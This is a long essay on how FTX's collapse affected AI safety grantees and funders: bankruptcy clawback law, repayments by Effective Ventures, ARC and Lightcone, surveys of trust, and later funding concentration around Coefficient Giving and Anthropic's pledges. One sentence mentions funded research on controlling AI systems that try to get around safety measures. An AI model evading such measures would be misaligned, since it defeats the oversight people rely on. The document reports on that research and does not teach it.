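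The U.S. *Religious Liberty and Charitable Donation Protection Act of 1998* protects only gifts "made by a natural person", which excludes companies. Arrowsmith and Falabella point out in *A Trustee's Dilemma* that the protection also doesn't apply if the donor meant to defraud creditors. So a grantee who persuaded a court to treat the money as Bankman-Fried's personal gift could still lose because of his fraud.

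Arrowsmith and Falabella describe two churches that received about $1.35 million and $375,000 from Floyd Dent. Much of Dent's money had come from a blood-testing laboratory that later went bankrupt, through a sales company he partly owned. A bankruptcy court ruled in 2024 that the 1998 protection did not cover people who receive a bankrupt company's money secondhand, even though the churches had done nothing wrong and Dent was a natural person. The judge accepted that this could put a charity in a difficult position but said it was up to Congress to fix. Arrowsmith and Falabella were not neutral, since Arrowsmith was the trustee suing the churches and Falabella was his lawyer, but the court had agreed with them on this point.

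The ruling matters here because some FTX grants may have reached grantees through the FTX Foundation, a separate legal entity that doesn't seem to have been among the bankrupt companies. To recover such a grant, the estate would first have had to undo the payment to the foundation and then trace the money to the grantee. This would have made a claim more work but would not have ruled it out.

### A $60,000 grant

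Suppose one of the bankrupt FTX companies paid an alignment researcher $60,000 on 1 September 2022. By the bankruptcy filing 71 days later, she had spent $20,000 on rent and computing. At that rate, the remaining $40,000 would last less than five months.

The payment falls within the 90 days, so the estate may have a preference claim if FTX already owed her the money. If she signed an agreement on 20 August that entitled her to the grant, the estate can argue that the payment settled a debt, and she can respond that FTX paid it exactly as agreed. If FTX made no commitment before it paid her, there was no earlier debt and the claim fails.

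A fraudulent-transfer claim doesn't require an earlier debt. The estate would have to prove that the company was insolvent on 1 September, but the grantee would struggle to show that the company got anything in return for its money. The claim would cover the full $60,000, including the $20,000 she no longer has, because it depends on how much she received.

If the money came through the foundation, she has a better argument. A second-hand recipient has a defense if they gave value for the money, in good faith and without knowing about the problem. A contract to do research for the foundation might count as value, whereas the churches had given nothing in exchange for Dent's donations.

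She has to decide what to do with the $40,000 long before a court answers any of this.

| Her choice | If the estate never sues | If the estate wins the full $60,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spend it on the research | She finishes the work and owes nothing | She owes $60,000 and has none of the grant left |
| Hold it | She still has $40,000 | She pays $40,000 from the grant and $20,000 of her own |
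| Return it without a release | She has nothing left and owes nothing | She owes another $20,000 |
| Return it in exchange for a full release | She has nothing left and owes nothing | This can't happen, because the release ended the claim |

In December 2022, FTX announced a process for voluntarily returning funds. In *Process for returning FTX funds announced*, Molly told grantees that it was crucial to get a release, the estate's written promise to make no further claims, and recommended seeing a bankruptcy lawyer first. A commenter added that returning money before 31 December might have tax advantages, which left anyone who wanted to meet that date only a few days to find a lawyer.

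Holding the money is the safest choice if she has another income. Otherwise, she has to stop the research and look for a job while $40,000 sits in her bank account. The small size of her grant gives her some protection, though. If the estate's lawyers charged $1,000 an hour and needed 40 hours to win, the estate would spend $40,000 to recover at most $60,000, and she might not be able to pay.

### What the estate recovered without suing

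The estate began by asking people who had received FTX money, in early February 2023, to return it by the end of the month, according to The Deep Dive's *Future Fund Beneficiaries Still Scrambling Months After FTX Collapse*. The notice didn't mention the Future Fund directly, and none of the fund's grantees had yet received a formal demand.

By May 2024, the estate had collected about $70 million from more than 50 non-profits without going to court. Molly's forum post *FTX Examiner Report* relays this figure from a court-appointed examiner. It covers donations by the whole FTX group, not only the Future Fund. The estate's lawyers worked down a list of over 1,200 donations, pursuing the largest first, and concluded that the smallest would cost more to recover than they were worth.

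The largest known repayment came from Effective Ventures, the legal home of the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours. Its British and American charities paid the estate $26,786,503, equal to the total they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. If the examiner's total includes this payment, the remaining $43 million came from about 50 organisations, an average of less than $900,000 each.

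Effective Ventures' *EV updates* explains that every dollar paid to the estate had either come from FTX or been set aside with the original donor's knowledge and support, so new donors could be sure their gifts wouldn't go to FTX's creditors. A commenter in *Habryka's Quick takes* thought that the American charity had probably found no workable defence for the 2022 money and had paid it in full so that the estate would drop its claims over 2018 and 2019. The commenter added that the charity might also have wanted to avoid the bad publicity of a court case.

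The Alignment Research Center (ARC) decided to return its $1.25 million grant before anyone could force it to. ARC wrote in *Funding from FTX* (2022) that the money "morally (if not legally)" belonged to FTX's customers or creditors. It set the grant aside and returned it in 2024, after deducting its legal and administrative costs. ARC called the decision particularly easy because it had spent little of the money and other supporters were willing to replace it.

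The estate also investigated the Center for AI Safety, which had received at least $6.5 million. In October 2023, the estate asked the court for a subpoena to get information about the payments and any contracts, Bloomberg Law reported. The estate would need this evidence to decide whether to claim repayment.

### Lightcone and the money it had spent

Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, had received about $4 million in grants and spent almost all of it by the time FTX collapsed. It offered the estate about $700,000, most of its roughly $900,000 in assets and cash. The estate refused without a counter-offer and sued in 2024. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, gave this account in an EA Forum discussion and wrote that Lightcone would fight the case.

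The estate claimed about $5 million from Lightcone. About $1 million of this was a deposit that FTX had paid towards a property purchase. Habryka wrote that the deposit had never belonged to Lightcone. The purchase went through on 4 November 2022, a week before the bankruptcy, and the company holding the deposit then couldn't find anyone at FTX to return it to. Three of the six payments listed in the complaint were made in the 90 days before the bankruptcy.

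A commenter asked why Lightcone hadn't given the money back. Habryka answered that nearly all of it was gone, and that Lightcone had run out of money by early 2023. He had asked Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund for money to repay FTX's creditors, but Open Philanthropy declined and the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave barely enough to cover Lightcone's existing debts. He also admitted that he had left some of the estate's messages unanswered on the advice of every lawyer he consulted, but had come to think this was "kind of a mistake".

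Habryka thought Congress should extend the 1998 protection to gifts from companies and foundations. A commenter who knew the law well doubted that this would have helped Lightcone, because its fraud exception would still have applied. A limit based on a company's profits would have protected little, since FTX had reported huge losses to the tax authorities. Protecting gifts made only months before a bankruptcy would also encourage a failing company to give away whatever it had left. These are good reasons not to protect gifts like FTX's automatically, but without that protection, a charity's only practical way to make a large company donation safe is to wait years before spending it.

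### The suit that named Beckstead

In July 2023, the estate sued to recover about $71 million that had gone mostly to life-science companies (The Block, *FTX administrators file to recover $71M*, 2023). Most of the money had passed through Latona, a Bahamian company that presented itself as part of the FTX Foundation. The defendants included Bankman-Fried, the foundation, several of the companies, Latona's former head Ross Rheingans-Yoo, and Nick Beckstead.

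The only count against Beckstead concerned a $3.25 million donation to one of the companies, Platform Life Sciences. The estate alleged that he and Rheingans-Yoo had helped Bankman-Fried breach his duties to FTX by approving a payment that would bring FTX nothing of equivalent value. It did not allege that either man knew about the fraud against customers. Its complaint quoted Beckstead's criticism of Latona's investments.

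Platform Life Sciences argued that the court had no jurisdiction over it and lost in *Alameda Research Ltd. & FTX Trading Ltd. v. Platform Life Sciences, Inc* (2023). The ruling decided only where the case could proceed, not whether the company had to repay anything or whether the allegations against Beckstead were true.

Rheingans-Yoo and the estate were in court again in January 2026, this time over money FTX owed him. He wanted $650,000 of his bonus to go to 1Day Sooner, the pandemic charity that had left its own FTX grant unspent in 2022. The trust that had taken over the estate's work objected. Judge Karen Owens ruled that the trust had no credible basis for objecting, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-FTX Employee Can Give Bonus to Effective Altruism Group* (2026). *FTX Trust Hit With Sanctions After Ch. 11 Donation Fight Loss* (Sullivan, 2026) reported that the trust also faced sanctions.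 The trust appealed two days later.

### Small grants and the end of the time to sue

The estate treated individuals less consistently. Molly knew of many people with grants under $50,000 who received letters demanding repayment. Others heard nothing, or couldn't tell whether a message was real. In *FTX, Golden Geese, and the Widow's Mite*, the writer Elizabeth says she received $33,000 in two grants from a regrantor in summer 2022. Her only message from the estate looked so much like a scam that she ignored it, and nobody followed up.

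The estate had two years from the bankruptcy filing to sue, so the deadline passed in November 2024. In *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*, Molly wrote that grantees should now be safe unless the estate had already sued them or they had signed an agreement giving it more time. Neither a letter demanding money nor negotiations over it extended the deadline. A grantee from New Zealand replied that a claim might still be possible there for six years, though he doubted that anyone would hire local lawyers to recover a small grant.

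Not every lawsuit filed in time reached a judgment. In July 2025, the estate agreed to drop six cases over roughly $28.75 million in political donations, according to *FTX Ends 6 Suits Over Political Donations In Ch. 11* (Wittenberg, 2025).

If the researcher with $60,000 had held her remaining $40,000 for two years and received nothing more than a demand, she would very probably have been free to keep it. Someone in the same position who quickly returned the money because they thought it was right would have been $40,000 poorer.

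### Whether grantees should have kept the money

The main argument for returning grants is that FTX had no right to give the money away. The customers were as innocent as the grantees and had received nothing from the research.

The forum post *IMPCO, don't injure yourself by returning FTXFF money* argued that grantees who had done the work had earned the money like anyone else who performs a service, and that those who were still going to do the work could keep it too. It said that those who couldn't finish might return some of the money once it was clear that customers would receive it, but should first keep enough to cover a month of looking for a new job.

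This is a reasonable view of what a worker deserves, but a court considering a fraudulent-transfer claim looks at what FTX received. The post's argument is based on what the grantee gave up, since a researcher who worked for three months could have earned a salary elsewhere in that time.

The argument is weaker for organisations. A commenter on Elizabeth's post imagined a fraudster giving $500,000 to a cancer charity, which spends it on cancer research. The charity exists to fund such research, so it hasn't made a sacrifice as a worker has, and repaying the money would leave it only slightly worse off than if it had never received the gift. That assumes the charity can find $500,000. Lightcone couldn't have repaid $4 million without new donors, whose gifts to an AI safety group would have gone to FTX's customers instead.

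Elizabeth accepted that people could keep what they had earned or already spent, which she defined broadly to include taxes due on a grant and the cost of moving home for a woman who had changed countries because of one. About a fifth of her own grant was left, and she thought keeping it would reward theft, because a thief who steals to fund favourite projects gets what they wanted if the projects keep the money. She therefore decided against using it for another project, even though her regrantor had given her permission before the bankruptcy.

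She emailed the estate for months to offer the money back and got no answer. She then planned to give it to Feeding America, a charity working on hunger in the United States, because FTX had shown little interest in that cause. Her principle would do the most good if future fraudsters expected their grantees to behave the same way. One person giving away about $6,000 won't create that expectation, but she was also trying to persuade other grantees to join her.

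### After FTX repaid its customers

On 7 October 2024, a judge approved a plan to repay FTX's customers in full, with interest. The estate expected to have up to $16.3 billion and owed customers and other non-government creditors about $11 billion, according to *FTX has billions more than needed to pay*. Most customers would receive about 118% of what their accounts were worth on the day of the bankruptcy. The extra money came mainly from rising cryptocurrency prices, and the estate also sold FTX's stake in Anthropic.

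The plan took effect in January 2025, and the first payments were due within 60 days. The estate was still working through disputed claims in June 2026, when the court let it reduce its reserve for those claims by $600 million (Sullivan, 2026, *FTX Trust Cleared For $600M Disputed Claim Fund Reduction*).

Many customers didn't think this fully compensated them. The estate paid them in cash, based on prices in November 2022, when the market was very low. By the time the judge approved the plan, bitcoin was worth nearly four times as much, according to Blockworks' *The FTX saga is finally coming to an end*. A customer with $10,000 of bitcoin in November 2022 would get about $11,800, but the same bitcoin would have been worth nearly $40,000 when the plan was approved. The estate's lawyers answered that it couldn't return the coins because FTX had never had them.

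The repayment of FTX's customers weakens one argument for returning a grant, which is that customers would otherwise go without the money FTX owed them. Even before the plan, returned grants could do little for each customer. The $70 million that the estate had collected from non-profits by May 2024 was less than half a percent of the $16.3 billion, and about $64 for every $10,000 the estate owed. For some of the charities, returning a grant meant giving up a year's funding.

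It weakens Elizabeth's argument much less. Judge Lewis Kaplan, who sentenced Bankman-Fried, compared the claim that repayment excused the fraud to a thief saying it was fine to rob a bank because he had spent the money on lottery tickets and won. FTX's customers were exposed to a risk they never agreed to, and they were repaid because prices happened to rise.

Nobody deciding what to do with a grant in November 2022 could have counted on FTX customers being repaid in full. ARC wrote at the time that it might change its mind about returning its grant if customers unexpectedly got all their money back. It returned the grant anyway, in the year the court approved the bankruptcy plan.

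## Trust in AI safety funders and changes in grantmaking, 2022 to 2026

The Future Fund, which asked people to trust its judgement about dangers that might be decades away, lasted less than nine months. The economist Tyler Cowen thought its failure to foresee its own collapse should count against that judgement. In a Marginal Revolution post, *A simple point about existential risk* (2022), he wrote that "hardly anyone associated with Future Fund saw the existential risk to…Future Fund", although they were as close to it as anyone could be. He therefore doubted that they could predict threats to humanity, which come from far more complex and distant systems. He thought many of those threats stem mainly from hubris and human frailty, so he preferred investing in talent and good institutions to fine-tuning predictions.

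The argument matters more for AI safety than for most charitable work because donors and applicants have few results to check and must rely more on the funder's judgement.

### Whether missing FTX's collapse was the same kind of mistake

Many effective altruists replied that a company's failure and human extinction are different subjects. In a parody quoted on the EA Forum, a climatologist is wounded in a mass shooting, and a journalist asks why anyone should believe his temperature forecasts for 2200 when he couldn't predict a shooting in his own neighbourhood.

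One commenter thought a fairer comparison would be a climate organisation that built its headquarters on a flood plain and didn't buy insurance. If the building flooded, people would have some reason to doubt the organisation's advice on climate risk. The commenter argued that the Future Fund's staff presented themselves as good judges of catastrophic risk in general, so missing one so close to them should lower their standing.

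Another commenter tried to estimate how much the missed collapse should reduce trust. The commenter imagined a stranger who predicts an epidemic of "pigeon flu" next month. If the stranger had been badly wrong about Covid-19, Ebola and SARS, that would be a strong reason to ignore the warning. Elementary errors in a statistics paper would be a weaker reason, and a terrible record at video games would hardly matter. The commenter considered the missed collapse about as relevant as the statistical errors, because it was embarrassing evidence about general competence but not a failed forecast of the same kind. This seems about right, except that the fund's own plans for reducing AI risk depended on continued funding.

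A commenter also argued that there was no forecast to judge, since nobody seems to have studied FTX carefully and estimated its chance of collapse. If a researcher had done so and given it a tiny chance, that would probably have been a bad forecast. The commenter thought Cowen's argument would work better as a warning about dangers that nobody has considered. Longtermists had allowed for such dangers in principle. In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unforeseen human causes over the next century at about 1 in 30.

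The same commenter noted that anyone could have entered the fund's project ideas competition with a proposal to investigate Bankman-Fried's businesses, and apparently nobody did. This is a weak defence, because the entrants wanted a prize from his fund and few people would try to win one by proposing to investigate him.

The reply about professional investors is stronger, because investors, employees and traders with money at stake all missed the fraud. FTX had raised about $2 billion from outsiders, including roughly $200 million from the venture capital firm Sequoia and $100 million each from SoftBank and a Canadian teachers' pension plan. Many FTX employees kept their savings on the exchange, and professional traders who used it risked ruin.

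A venture investor can lose everything on half of its companies and still do well if the other half succeed, but many Future Fund grantees depended on one donor, and the effective altruism movement had also lent Bankman-Fried its reputation. Investors often decide quickly because founders are in a hurry, whereas some effective altruists had known him for almost a decade. *How could we have avoided this*, a forum post, lists things that people in the movement already knew, including that about half of Alameda's staff had left at once and that Bankman-Fried held a very large share of the movement's wealth.

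People could have prepared for the money running out without detecting a fraud. One forum member compared this to wearing a seat belt, which people do without predicting an accident on that trip. Cowen's claim is too broad, because 80,000 Hours had warned in 2021 about a crash, so some people close to the fund saw that its money might disappear. It is more damaging that the fund made large promises without a reserve to cover them.

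### What leaders had heard about Bankman-Fried

Reporters soon found that some of the movement's leaders had been warned about Bankman-Fried's character. Semafor's *Effective Altruism group debated Sam Bankman-Fried’s ethics in 2018* (2022) appeared a week after the bankruptcy. The following March, TIME's *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried* gave a much fuller account, based on documents and interviews with seven people familiar with the matter.

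In April 2018, four Alameda executives confronted Bankman-Fried and asked him to resign as chief executive. They had prepared a document in which they accused him of gross negligence, misreporting numbers and resisting stronger accounting, and wrote that "Sam will lie, and distort the truth for his own gain." He refused, and the four resigned, along with roughly half of the firm's 30 employees.

Four people told TIME that Alameda co-founder Tara Mac Aulay and others warned MacAskill, Beckstead and Karnofsky before and after the confrontation. At least three people spoke to MacAskill. One senior figure in the movement wrote in an email that MacAskill had dismissed concerns about Bankman-Fried's trustworthiness as "rumor". Sources said leaders had treated the dispute as typical start-up squabbling or one person's word against another's. Mac Aulay also had critics from her time running the Centre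 for Effective Altruism, which may have made some leaders less willing to believe her.

The people who gave the warnings did not report specific crimes, and they told the magazine they had not foreseen a fraud on this scale. Prosecutors dated the fraud from 2019, after most of these events. But the warnings covered dishonesty, missing records and the mixing of pools of money, all of which later mattered at FTX.

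The warnings weaken the defence that judging a donor is a different skill from judging a research plan. Former colleagues had described Bankman-Fried's character to the leaders, so they didn't need to infer it from his public statements or FTX's accounts. The leaders could have asked for an independent audit, insisted that he put several years of grants into a separate account, or declined to vouch for him. MacAskill answered "Very much so!" in 2022 when Elon Musk, who was buying Twitter, asked whether he vouched for Bankman-Fried.

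After the collapse, MacAskill wrote that he had trusted Bankman-Fried and that, if Bankman-Fried had misused customers' money, he had betrayed MacAskill too. MacAskill and Beckstead declined to answer TIME's detailed questions, citing an independent investigation that Effective Ventures had launched in December 2022. Karnofsky didn't respond.

Effective Ventures later announced that the investigators had found no evidence that anyone there knew about the fraud. This clears its people of the most serious suspicion but leaves open whether they should have acted on the warnings, since someone can know that a donor lies and keeps poor accounts without knowing that he is stealing.

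### The donor, the grantmakers and the reasoning

FTX's collapse gave people reasons to distrust Bankman-Fried, the staff who chose the grants, and the long arguments that linked those grants to humanity's survival. The case against Bankman-Fried is the simplest because a jury convicted him, but his guilt doesn't affect whether a particular piece of alignment research would work.

The case against the staff depends on what they knew and what they could have done about it. Beckstead had heard warnings about the donor and still ran a fund that depended on him. This is a fair reason to doubt his handling of donors and perhaps his management of risk, but a weaker reason to doubt his choice of grants, which outside experts often helped him make.

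The bankruptcy is least informative about the fund's reasoning. For example, it did not strengthen or weaken any step in the argument that Gabriel Recchia's experiment with AI-written critiques would lead to safer AI. But some steps in the fund's wider reasoning depended on personal estimates, such as Beckstead's 15% chance of catastrophe given AGI. People who had accepted that number because they trusted him had some reason to be less confident in it after the bankruptcy.

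How much less to trust the staff's judgment of distant risks depends on how often good judges would make the same mistake. Someone might start by thinking the staff were equally likely to be good or poor judges of these risks. If 80% of good judges and 95% of poor ones would have missed the fraud, the chance that the staff were good judges falls from 50% to about 46%. If 40% of good judges and 80% of poor ones would have kept relying on Bankman-Fried after hearing the warnings, that evidence alone lowers the chance from 50% to 33%. These percentages are invented, but they show why the early warnings matter more to Cowen's conclusion than the missed fraud does.

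### What surveys found

Rethink Priorities surveyed effective altruists in December 2022 with help from the Centre for Effective Altruism. The resulting report, *FTX Community Response Survey Results*, covers 1,312 people, of whom 1,012 answered extra questions in the movement's annual survey and 300 used a separate link. Another 2,555 people completed the annual survey but not the extra questions.

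| Response to the FTX crisis | Share who agreed |
| --- | --- |
| It gave me concerns about organisations such as the Centre for Effective Altruism and Open Philanthropy | 58% |
| It gave me concerns about the community and its norms | 55% |
| It gave me concerns about the leaders of those organisations | 48% |
| I am less likely to associate myself with effective altruism publicly | 38% |
| I have lost substantial trust in public figures or leaders in effective altruism | 31% |
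| It gave me concerns about effective altruism's principles or philosophy | 25% |

On average, respondents rated their satisfaction with the community 0.54 points lower on a 10-point scale than they remembered it being at the start of November. Memory is a poor measure of such a small change, but Rethink Priorities also compared answers by date and found that satisfaction fell after the crisis began, at every level of involvement in the movement.

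These questions mostly measure trust in the movement's leaders and organisations. The question about losing trust excluded FTX and Alameda employees, so it didn't cover Bankman-Fried. The question about principles comes closest to measuring trust in the reasoning, and two-thirds of respondents disagreed that the crisis had given them concerns about the movement's principles. But someone could accept the principle of doing as much good as possible and still doubt a seven-step argument that a particular grant will prevent an AI catastrophe, and none of the questions covered that kind of doubt.

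In a separate set of questions about trust in three organisations, respondents trusted Open Philanthropy, the only large grantmaker of the three, the most. People who prioritised longtermist causes, including AI risk, were also less concerned than others and trusted the main organisations more. This may be because they understood the work better or because they had more invested in it, including their careers.

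Rethink Priorities repeated some questions a year later with a smaller sample of 398. Its *Updates on community health survey results* reports average satisfaction of 6.77, down from 6.99 shortly after the collapse. Trust in Open Philanthropy and the Centre for Effective Altruism had also fallen slightly. Of the respondents, 46% wanted the community to change more in response to FTX than it already had, and 31% had stopped using the name "EA" while still promoting its ideas.

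The follow-up also shows that people can misremember how satisfied they were. Respondents matched across both surveys had reported an average satisfaction of 7.4 just after the collapse, but a year later they remembered it as 6.9. That 0.5-point error is about as large as the whole drop that people had reported from memory in December 2022. The researchers suggested that respondents may have been remembering a later, worse month, after more details had come out.

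By then, other complaints were more common than FTX. Of the 304 people who gave reasons for dissatisfaction, 20% named leadership as a very important one, 16% named too much focus on AI, existential risk or longtermism, and 13% named FTX. In a much larger survey in 2024, average satisfaction was 7.11, close to the 7.26 of 2020. These surveys all miss people who left the movement and stopped answering.

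The general public seems to have paid less attention. *Pulse 2024*, a survey of Americans, found that more than half of those who had heard of effective altruism felt at least slightly positive about it, and only nine respondents alluded to FTX.

A few days after the bankruptcy, Kahn predicted that AI safety might suffer if effective altruism fell into disrepute, because disillusioned students would choose other fields. There is little sign that this happened on a large scale. By October 2025, the training organisation BlueDot Impact had taught more than 4,500 people in its AI safety courses, and Coefficient Giving (then Open Philanthropy) thought progress in AI had greatly increased the number of qualified researchers interested in safety. Even so, some people who would have entered the field through effective altruism may have stayed away.

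### What later funders kept

Regranting continued in a more public form after the Future Fund ended. Manifund, which credits the fund with pioneering the model, publishes its proposals and decisions on its website.

A stranger can post a project on Manifund without knowing a regrantor, and readers can see which regrantors funded friends. But applicants can also study what each regrantor has liked before, as commenters had feared in July 2022. Manifund's grants are also small, averaging about $26,000 in 2025, when it made 234 grants worth about $6 million.

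Several other funders offer quick or frequent grants. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a guide from the summer of 2026, describes these:

| Funder | How it works | Approximate AI safety giving |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Manifund | Public proposals and independent regrantors, with some decisions in days | $6 million in 2025 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Pools money from several donors to fill urgent gaps | $10 million in 2025 |
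| Long-Term Future Fund | Grants of $5,000 to $200,000, mostly for individuals and new projects | $3 million in 2025 |
| BlueDot Impact | Fast grants for individuals and new projects | $4 million planned for 2026 |
| Lightcone Commons | Four rounds a year with a panel of evaluators | $20 million planned for 2026 |

Oliver Habryka runs Lightcone Commons. His organisation had tried a fast round called Lightspeed Grants in 2023. Lightcone Commons uses the same panel method as the Survival and Flourishing Fund but aims to take less of everyone's time. Its first round closed on 23 August 2026, with recommendations due two months later. That is much slower than the Future Fund's 14-day target, but it gives several people time to disagree about a project. Its initial funding came from Jaan Tallinn, Dustin Moskovitz, the Long-Term Future Fund and others, so it doesn't depend on a single donor.

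Open calls continued mainly as requests for proposals, in which a funder names a subject and invites applications on it. Coefficient Giving finds most of its grants through its own research, but it also publishes such requests. For AI governance, Open Philanthropy invited short expressions of interest and aimed to keep the form "open indefinitely", though it might pause the form if it had too few staff to read the replies. An open form avoids the short deadline of the Future Fund's open call.

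The form also let applicants say whether their materials could be shared with other potential funders. That could help someone whose theory of impact doesn't persuade the first reader. But Open Philanthropy noted that each of the other donors it advised gave far less to AI governance than it did, and was usually interested in only a narrow part of what it recommended.

Funders still favor projects with a clear case for their impact. Longview Philanthropy's Emerging Challenges Fund looks for projects with "legible" theories of impact that will appeal to a wide range of donors. This is sensible for a fund that has to explain its grants to many contributors, but it makes it harder to fund work whose value is difficult to explain, such as early mathematical research or politically awkward campaigning.

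The stories are easier to check than in 2022, when many of the AI systems they concerned didn't exist. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) cites grants whose results outsiders can see, including one for Cybench, a test of AI systems' hacking ability that evaluators now use before companies release models. Coefficient Giving also funded Redwood Research's work on keeping AI systems under control even if they try to get around safety measures, which researchers at the UK AI Security Institute have since taken up.

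Readers can verify that evaluators use Cybench. It is harder to show that the results led a company to delay or change a dangerous model, and harder still to show that this prevented a catastrophe. Coefficient Giving also chose these examples to persuade new donors, so they are probably among its best. Even so, a sceptic can use them to test more of the argument than anyone could in 2022. Better AI models probably did more to make this possible than any change in how funders choose grants.

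### How much of the money comes from one funder

When the Future Fund disappeared, AI safety lost its second large funder and became more dependent on Open Philanthropy. In early 2025, Benjamin Todd estimated that more than half of all philanthropic money for AI safety came through Open Philanthropy from Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. He called this "an extreme degree of centralisation" and noted that many organisations received about 80% of their budgets from this source. His post *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities* lists organisations and research that Open Philanthropy was not funding, or not fully funding, including many think tanks outside the United States and most research on the theory of agents.

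The figures in *AI safety funder bulletin* suggest an even larger share. Its eleven funders gave about $554 million in 2025, of which Coefficient Giving gave $400 million:

| | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coefficient Giving | $400M | $1,000M |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $350M |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $30M |
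| All other listed funders | $29M | $50M |
| Coefficient Giving's share | about 72% | about 56% |

These shares are rough. Several entries are guesses from public information, some dollars may be counted twice because funders give to one another, and two small funders have no estimate for 2026. But the direction of change is probably right. If the plans hold, Coefficient Giving will give two and a half times as much in 2026, but its share will fall because giving by Longview and the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, will grow faster.

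In October 2025, Coefficient Giving wrote that it and Good Ventures accounted for "a concentrated share" of the field's philanthropy, and asked other donors to "correct our blind spots and make new bets". As an example, it said it had been slow to see that technical safety research was becoming more valuable as AI improved, and was glad that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund had been supporting such work independently.

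Many of its best grantees also want only a minority of their money to come from one source. Suppose a group will accept no more than half its budget from Good Ventures and has raised $300,000 elsewhere. Good Ventures can then give up to $300,000, and each extra $100,000 from outside lets it give another $100,000. Coefficient Giving estimated that the opportunities it recommends to outside donors are typically two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' next dollar for AI safety. Coefficient Giving is trying to attract donors, but the matching effect is at least one clear reason why outside donations could be more cost-effective.

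This is an improvement on 2022, because a group with four donors can lose one and keep working. But the group also has to persuade four funders, and their views may not be very different. If all four rely on advice from Coefficient Giving's staff, they could all reject a project those staff dislike.

The shortage of grantmakers makes this more likely. Coefficient Giving's technical safety team had three grant investigators in November 2025 and evaluated more than $140 million of grants that year, or about $47 million per investigator. One of its staff guessed that only 30 to 60 people in the world seriously evaluated AI safety grants. By summer 2026, Coefficient Giving had about 70 people working on AI safety grantmaking, but new donors who want independent advice still have few people to ask.

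### The Anthropic fortunes and the comparison with FTX

Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude, listed its shares in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that its seven co-founders have said they will give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the listing price. Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund, and it matches employees' gifts of stock.

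The $112 billion is almost seven times the $16.5 billion that Bankman-Fried and his colleagues at FTX had in 2021. The founders haven't promised it all to AI safety. But if they gave away 5% of it each year and a tenth of that went to AI safety, the field would receive $560 million a year, about as much as all eleven funders in the bulletin gave in 2025.

The value of the pledges can also change quickly. When Fortune (2026) reported them in January, Forbes estimated each founder's wealth at $3.7 billion, which made the pledges worth about $21 billion. Their value had grown more than fivefold by November, and it could fall just as fast. Many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027.

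Observers had begun comparing this money with FTX's well before the listing. Dina (2026), in *Tech IPOs could deliver tens of billions to effective-altruist philanthropy*, described the movement as still recovering from FTX. On the EA Forum, one member recalled that people had left their jobs in 2022 to start AI safety organisations, and that the money then disappeared while the number of people seeking it stayed high. The member guessed that perhaps hundreds had made career decisions they later regretted, but added that Anthropic is not FTX. An Anthropic employee warned readers not to treat a listing as certain.

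Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting pandemics, gave the clearest reason to reject the comparison with FTX. In Transformer's March 2026 article *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, he said that donations of legitimately earned shares wouldn't be clawed back even if the AI industry collapsed. Anthropic also has a real product and revenue. A grantee who has been paid would therefore be much safer than one paid by FTX.

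A grantee waiting for a second payment would be less safe. Legitimate companies can lose most of their value too, and the pledges are not legally binding. Émile Torres, a critic of effective altruism, told Transformer that some of the movement's leading figures had already drifted from their values. Leif Wenar, a Stanford philosopher also very critical of the movement, expected most Anthropic employees to honour their pledges.

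Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs a wild animal charity, told Pollard that effective altruists had learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder. Having several funders may not be enough, however, if their wealth depends on the same assets. The Future Fund had four main donors, and their fortunes collapsed together. A group funded by an Anthropic founder, several Anthropic employees and the OpenAI Foundation would still be exposed to a fall in the value of AI companies. Moskovitz and Tuna were also early investors in Anthropic, though they moved their stake into a non-profit and much of their wealth comes from elsewhere. To protect itself, a group would need donors with different kinds of assets, or enough cash to survive a crash.

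Some critics object to the donors themselves. *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad* (Shultz, 2026) complains that the listing has made many effective altruists, open or otherwise, extremely rich. The more specific worry is conflicts of interest, which were a smaller problem with FTX because Bankman-Fried's exchange had no product that alignment researchers were supposed to judge. Anthropic's employees may soon fund organisations that test Anthropic's models or argue for laws the company would have to obey.

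This could change how applicants describe their impact even if no donor asks them to. An applicant who wants money from Anthropic's staff has a reason to describe a project that leads careful companies to adopt better safety methods while they keep building AI. An applicant who thinks those companies should stop will find it harder to persuade the same donors. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, a group that campaigns to halt advanced AI development, has already accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund the group to serve Anthropic's interests. Coefficient Giving is the main funder of Transformer, which reported the accusation.

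Some recipients have limited whose money they accept. METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, told Transformer that it doesn't take money from AI companies, their executives, or people it works with directly on major risk decisions, and that it has turned down donations to protect its impartiality. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, does take money from large AI companies. In March 2026, the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had no published policy on donations from those companies' employees.
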